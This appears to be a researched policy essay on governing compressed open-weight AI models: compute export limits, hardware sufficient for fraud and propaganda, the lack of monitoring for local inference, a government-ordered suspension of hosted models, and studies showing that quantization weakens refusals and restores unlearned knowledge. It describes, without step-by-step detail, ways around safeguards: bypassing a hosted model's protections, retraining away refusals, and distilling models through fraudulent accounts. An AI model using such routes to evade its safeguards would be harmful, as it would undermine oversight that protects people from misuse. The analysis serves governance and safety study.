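The rule uses the precision that gives the highest result and sets its main limit at 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming GPU exceeds that at every precision:

| Bits per operation | Trillion operations per second | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 419 | about 6,700 |
| 8 | 838 | about 6,700 |
| 4 | 1,676 | about 6,700 |

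Multiplying by the number of bits closes a loophole. Without it, a company could stay below a limit written for 16-bit arithmetic by building a chip that is slow at 16 bits but very fast at 4. The formula also avoids penalising a chip merely because it can split its 16-bit units into smaller ones.

But the formula counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model works almost as well with 4-bit weights and activations, each 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one. A chip just under the limit can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones. A permitted chip can therefore do up to four times as much useful work when running models that tolerate 4-bit arithmetic, mainly when it processes prompts or serves many users.

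The formula also leaves out memory, which usually limits the speed for a single user. To stay under 4,800, Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, a version of its gaming card for China with about 30% less arithmetic speed but the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth. Both cards therefore have the same theoretical top speed when generating text for a single user. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and for other chips that match its bandwidth. It has changed the licensing terms several times since.

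Compression also lets a country short of data-centre chips serve more people with those it has. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in its 4-bit format, but at 16 bits its weights alone would fill about twenty. The country would still need thousands of chips to serve a large population.

These rules mostly don't apply to someone who runs a model at home. Export controls restrict sales to certain countries and don't limit what a customer in Ohio or Lyon can buy. Puri quotes US officials who justify the controls by citing the dangers of AI training and "inference at scale".

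### Abuse that fits on uncontrolled chips

Puri, who estimated how fast small models improve, also simulated how much hardware an abuser would need. He chose four kinds of abuse with well-documented cases: political propaganda from fake accounts, fraudulent e-mails to a company's staff, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake sexual images used for blackmail. He split each into steps that generate text, sound or pictures, and measured or calculated the arithmetic and memory traffic of each step.

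He then ran the calculation many times with different volumes, lengths and model sizes, up to 30 billion weights, and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions. For every kind of abuse, much of the range was within the capacity of a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, or Apple's M2 Ultra. US export rules restrict neither chip, and the V100 scores about 2,000 on the US measure. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even his highest estimates.

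These figures assume 16-bit models. Compression would reduce the memory needed and allow cheaper devices, but Puri's result doesn't depend on it.

Lowering the limits until they stopped such uses would affect many other people. Puri estimated the total arithmetic for five ordinary jobs:

| Job | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's e-mail at a company of 1,000 | 100–1,000 |
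| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1–10 million |

Puri's own inputs do not support his claim that every one of these jobs needs more compute than any of the campaigns. At two operations per weight per token, the smallest version of the propaganda campaign would take about 10,000 trillion operations, more than the table gives for the two lightest jobs, transcription and e-mail screening. Puri also uses 800,000 tokens in the e-mail estimate, although its inputs multiply to 10 million. Correcting this error would raise the compute for e-mail screening to about that of the smallest campaign.

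A weaker version of his conclusion holds. The harmful and ordinary jobs need overlapping amounts of compute, so no compute limit can separate them. A limit low enough to stop the propaganda would also stop the protein research.

The simulation shows that the hardware is sufficient, but not that the abuse would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models below 30 billion weights can run such campaigns, though he cites a study in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Compute may not be the main obstacle, since a fraudster also needs information about the victims and a way to collect the money, and neither depends on model size.

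### Nobody in a position to watch

Regulators could also try to monitor how people use models after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, such as keeping usage records, identifying customers, filtering outputs and suspending accounts. Fifteen of them build on technology that large providers already use. But the ratings are based on the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and Ansari treats local inference as a limit on their coverage instead of rating it separately.

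Ansari writes that a model on a consumer machine without a network supervisor has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Ansari supports this with a citation, not a measurement, but it follows from how local inference works, since the prompt, the weights and the answer all stay on one device. An app might keep its own records, but its user could choose a different app.

Ansari also rates each method against different adversaries. Seventeen of the twenty are inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, and none is fully adequate. This is mainly because those servers are outside the platforms that keep the records and enforce the rules. A person without a state's resources can also avoid those platforms by running any model that fits on a laptop.

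For such cases Ansari falls back on hardware controls, the subject of the April paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper covers another twenty methods, and the ones ready for use work best on large installations. Cloud companies have no billing records for computers that customers own, and they cannot cut off access to them.

Electricity use does not help detect AI running on small machines. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kWh a day, whereas a gaming PC running continuously at 600 watts uses 14 kWh a day, no more than some electric heaters.

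A chip could contain a meter that counts its operations, or a switch that disables it unless an authority renews its licence. According to Ansari, both are at the research stage. By one estimate in the paper, chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. The designs are meant for data-centre chips. Putting them in phones and gaming cards would give some authority control over hundreds of millions of private devices, but would not affect those already sold.

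To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues advise governments to focus on industrial-scale compute and leave small-scale use alone. The lack of monitoring on private devices is therefore partly deliberate.

### What still takes a data centre

Supporters of compute governance have acknowledged that it doesn't cover everything. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed specialised low-compute models with dangerous abilities among its limits, and wrote that other approaches would probably be needed for them. A few months later, Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, named quantization among the techniques that could put advanced abilities into small models and make thresholds less useful.

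Training a new frontier model still takes a data centre, however well people compress it afterwards. Bonsai 27B runs on a phone only because Alibaba first trained the original model. Compute controls can therefore influence which models exist, who trains them and what tests they go through before release.

Compute thresholds can also give society time to prepare. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that responsible development at the frontier can give society a chance to build defences before the same abilities spread. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, there are roughly 6 to 12 months before a home computer can match a new frontier model. That time is useful only if somebody tests the frontier model for the ability in question and others act on the result.

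Using AI on a large scale takes a data centre too. A gaming PC can generate fraudulent e-mails for one gang, but it cannot run an assistant for a city or thousands of software agents at once. Puri accepts that compute limits restrain abuse that grows worse with scale, such as mass surveillance, but adds that some harms need very little computation.

### Long thinking and the value of downloaded weights

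Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, is more hopeful about downloaded models. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. If future progress comes mainly from this extra computation, having the weights will matter less, because whoever runs the model must pay for that computation. Open-weight models would then be less useful and less dangerous.

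The same trend weakens training thresholds. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. With 10,000 times as much inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

The model would be as capable as models above both legal thresholds, but its training compute would fall below them. Counting inference as well would be difficult because the total would depend on how each person uses the model. Ord notes that many current methods reach a point where more inference no longer improves results, though developers are quickly finding ways to use more. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

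Low-bit weights make inference cheaper, but this only partly weakens Ord's argument about downloaded weights. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, going from 16-bit to one-bit weights made a 12-billion-parameter model run four times as fast for a single user. By Ord's rule, a fourfold increase in inference is worth about 2.6 times as much training compute, while a 10,000-fold increase is worth about 630 times as much.

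A private user can also simply wait. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the binary Bonsai 27B would need these times at the speeds PrismML measured:

| Inference multiplied by | RTX 5090 | iPhone 17 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | 1½ minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 2½ hours |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | 10½ days |

A graphics card could do better by attempting the same problem many times in parallel, although low-bit weights add little or no speed to large batches.

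Longer outputs can also offset some of the savings from compression. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests, a small 3-bit reasoning model wrote far more than the original and solved fewer problems. A heavily compressed model may therefore gain less from extra thinking time than Ord's rule predicts.

Ord's argument is strongest for work that needs a lot of inference every day, such as running a large team of agents. It is weaker for someone with one important problem and a computer that can run overnight.

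It also depends on the stage at which developers use their compute. Ord discusses a second possibility, in which they use heavy inference during training to produce better models. Reinforcement learning partly works this way, because the model generates many attempts and learns from the successful ones. The gains from o1 and o3 in Kaplan's comparison came partly from this kind of training. Once an open model's weights contain such gains, everyone who downloads it gets them without paying for the training, and compression lets more of those people run it at home.

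## Access controls that depend on a provider

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it handles every request, so it can control how people use the model after training ends. It doesn't have this control when someone runs a downloaded copy, because those requests don't go through its servers.

### What a provider can do

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the controls on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's hosted models. Safeguards make the model much harder to use for hacking, and Anthropic monitors for people who get past them. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study such attempts. The company suspects that no provider can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass, so it tries to make each bypass narrow or expensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly. This approach works only if the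 provider can see the requests sent to the model.

Open-weight models can also run on a provider's servers. Many companies rent access to them that way, and the hosting company then has most of the same powers:

| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Copy on a private device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | yes | yes | no |
| Log requests | yes | yes | no |
| Filter requests and answers | yes | yes | only if the user installs a filter |
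| Limit the rate of use | yes | yes | no, only the hardware limits it |
| Ban accounts | yes | yes, but the user can switch to another host | no |
| Patch faults | yes, for everyone at once | yes, on that host's copy | only if the user downloads a new version |
| Withdraw the model | yes | yes, from that service | no |

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, and its licence still applies. But the user can retrain the model to remove the refusals, and the publisher can enforce the licence only against people it can find.

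### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

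CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, probably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to check customers' nationality.

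Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected that the bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, though it supports a legal process for blocking unsafe releases.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, and lifted the controls on 30 June (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic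 set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order worked within hours because every copy in public use ran on servers that one company controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order could still have stopped the company's own service and further downloads from its website, but it could not have disabled copies already on private disks, and the government would not have known who had them.

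### Chinese open-weight models in American products

In November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China warned about models that nobody can withdraw. The committees' joint report (2026) examines how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

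The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. They write that once customers depend on such foreign technology, removing it takes years and costs billions of dollars. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports this as a forecast for the AI models too. The chairmen do see the same pattern emerging, but they describe replacing the models themselves as "months of work". They are more worried about finding the models, since a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products.

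Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models are in use. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. In August, 60% of the tokens that its American customers requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's billing records don't include copies that companies run on their own machines.

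### What compression adds

Neither case depended on compression. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it had never published the weights, and the chairmen's concerns would apply equally to 16-bit models in a company's data centre. Once someone had downloaded a 16-bit Llama model in 2023, Meta had as little control over its use as a provider now has over the use of a 1-bit model on someone's phone.

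Compression lets more people run the models they download. Most people would have to rent a GPU from a cloud company to run a 27-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and that company would know who was paying and could close the account. The binary version runs on a phone, and no company needs to be involved after the download.

Better compression does not weaken a provider's control over a closed model, because outsiders would need the weights to compress it. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, compression would make the copy smaller and cheaper to run, but it would probably still need a server.

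However, a rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them, a form of distillation. The House chairmen write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If the rival then publishes its own model's weights, people can run a model with some of those abilities at home.

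### What rounding does to refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so rounding the weights can change how often a model refuses.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with their higher-precision versions. In ten cases, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held up, so a check of text quality alone would have missed the change. The largest drops were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights. At 7 billion, the drops were between 11 and 16 points. Llama.cpp's milder formats, from about four bits upwards, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points.

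Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights at four bits:

- One produced harmful text more often in one of two settings. An automated judge put the increase at 6 points, and Kaya's own labels put it at 19, with a wide margin of error.
- One complied with 34.8% of harmful requests, down from 45.0%. It was not better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests that were worded in a similar way.
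- One showed no significant change.

None of the 8-bit versions changed significantly after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same size. On average, the random changes had almost no effect, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Two files with the same number of bits per weight can therefore behave differently. Measuring how well a model predicts text doesn't reliably reveal these shifts either. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to the second model, its predictions barely changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often.

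*Q-realign* (2026) describes how to round a model's weights to restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning has damaged. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes less than 40 minutes on one gaming GPU.

Weaker refusals matter most when nobody intended them, for example when a small business puts a compressed model into a chatbot for children. People who want a model without refusals can remove its safeguards deliberately. The House chairmen put the cost of doing this to one of the strongest open-weight models at a few thousand dollars of computing.

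Kadadekar and Kaya tested no binary or ternary models, and no model with more than 7 billion weights, so it is unclear how well a model such as Bonsai 27B keeps its refusals.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights can undo this. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. At eight bits, the results were close to those at full precision.

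Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the permitted 4-bit values are multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At eight bits the steps are a sixteenth as wide, so the two weights round to different values.

Later work supports this explanation. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization did the most damage to unlearning, while 8-bit quantization did little.

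Whether quantization brings back removed knowledge depends on the unlearning method. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), the knowledge did not consistently return at eight or four bits, even in a test of hazardous knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describe other methods whose effects mostly survive 4-bit rounding.

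Making unlearning robust can damage a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which makes larger changes to selected parts of the model, greatly reduced the return of knowledge, but in one version the model's score on a general trivia test fell to zero. Their main experiments used news articles and the Harry Potter novels, so the 83% figure does not show how much dangerous knowledge would return.

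### Testing before the weights are public

A developer can hold a model back only until it publishes the weights, so a test can prevent a release only if it happens before then. Companies increasingly commit to such tests. The number of companies with published safety frameworks for their most advanced models more than doubled during 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

Users will compress the official version of a model, which can change what it refuses, and some will remove its refusals altogether. Tests of the official version alone would miss both changes. A useful test therefore has to include the low-bit versions that most people will run and measure what the model can do when it no longer refuses anything.

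Even a thorough test is limited by what testers know at the time. If someone later finds a dangerous use, a hosting provider can add a filter, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do nothing about existing copies. Testing before release also requires the developer's cooperation. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. Its weights were public by then, so the finding could only help defenders prepare.

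### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also make the model less able to do harm. If the model never learns a harmful skill, a user can't unlock that skill by removing refusals, and rounding the weights can't bring it back.

Filtering training data is difficult to use against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill that developers want to improve. As models get better at programming, they may gain more hacking skill than the filtering removes. Filtering probably works better for abilities that depend on specialised facts found in few places. Even then, it makes misuse harder mainly for people who lack those facts, because anyone who has them can put them into the prompt or train the model on them.

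### Rules on use

Laws against fraud and blackmail apply whatever software the offender uses, so they cover crimes committed with a 1-bit model on a laptop as fully as those committed with a hosted model. The police do not need to have seen the computation to bring a case.

Legal penalties take effect only after the harm, and only if someone finds the offender, who may be in another country. Existing law has not stopped fraud. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to business e-mail scams, with or without AI. OpenAI has closed accounts used for cyberattacks, and Puri expects such bans to make offline models more attractive to criminals. A provider's logs can also serve as evidence, but an offender who runs a model locally can delete any logs it leaves.

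Rules are easier to enforce against companies, which have addresses, contracts and auditors. Under the European Union's revised product liability rules, a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for harm the model causes. Gomes notes that liability does little about misuse by people who are not running a business.

The House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring lists of the AI components in a product. An analyst quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* says a ban on downloading the models could conflict with the US constitution's protection of free speech, and considers government purchasing rules more workable.

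### Using the time before abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. The developers with the most compute can also use the savings to train stronger models, which they call the performance effect. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies, which can warn others before the abilities spread.

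Their argument is about training costs, but low-bit inference also has an access effect. Its performance effect is smaller, because compression below four bits helps a single user more than a data centre. Kembery points out that malicious users gain access too.

Defenders can have only a few months to prepare before an open-weight model matches one that a company has withheld. In April 2026 an American company judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House chairmen write that in September, five months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good at building complete cyberattacks. Defenders probably have longer before such a model runs on an ordinary PC, since models that run on home hardware have trailed the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months, but a criminal group can rent or buy a server instead.

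Five months is enough to fix many software flaws if defenders know about them, but not enough to get every hospital and small business to install the fixes. Other defences depend on people's judgement, which is hard to improve. In one study that Puri cites, people recognised images from a small image generator as fake only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing models are. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A model a year behind the frontier can still be good enough to attack systems that nobody has updated.

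### What people gain from running models themselves

Privacy is the most direct benefit of running a model locally. A lawyer or doctor can use a local model on confidential files without giving any company a copy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days. It has good safety reasons for this, but the monitoring used to catch attackers also records everyone else. Kembery adds that small local models may be easier to audit.

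A local model also works without a connection, which matters on ships, in remote clinics and during network failures. It does not change unless its owner changes it, so a business can keep using the exact version it tested.

The cost advantage of running a model privately is less clear. Uren reports that American hosted models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but this compares hosted services with each other, and the House committees did not estimate the cost of private use. Many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, so publishing the weights saves money even for people who never run a model themselves. Someone who already owns a suitable laptop pays little more than the cost of electricity to run a model locally.

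Independence from providers and governments is harder to put a monetary value on. In June, people around the world lost access to two models overnight because of a dispute between a company and a government. A local model would have kept working. It would have been weaker than Fable, but for many tasks a weaker model that always works is more useful than a better one that may disappear. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen of the House committees also accept that Chinese open-weight models can offer American companies competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation.

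### Can restriction make people less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model or even host one. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries combined have 52. Without open-weight models, people elsewhere would have to send their data to foreign providers, whose governments could cut off their access.

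If governments restrict these models and offer no alternative, Gomes expects some users to turn to unofficial copies and others to move to providers outside Western rules. The authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the people most determined to misuse it would still have it.

He has some indirect evidence that people find other ways to get restricted technology. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a 2025 survey knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples concern hardware and public AI services, so neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

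That probably depends on who stops. If only American companies stopped, users would switch to Chinese models, as many already have. If every leading developer stopped, people would keep their existing copies, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier each year. Restriction could then delay the spread of new dangerous abilities, but it would badly hurt the countries Gomes is concerned about. Such an agreement looks unlikely, although the House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

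Gomes would rather keep weights available and build safeguards into the chips that run them. Phones and PCs people already own would lack these safeguards, and he acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the transition. The House committees want a national programme to develop American open-weight models. These would reduce dependence on China, but the US government could not recall them either once people had downloaded them.
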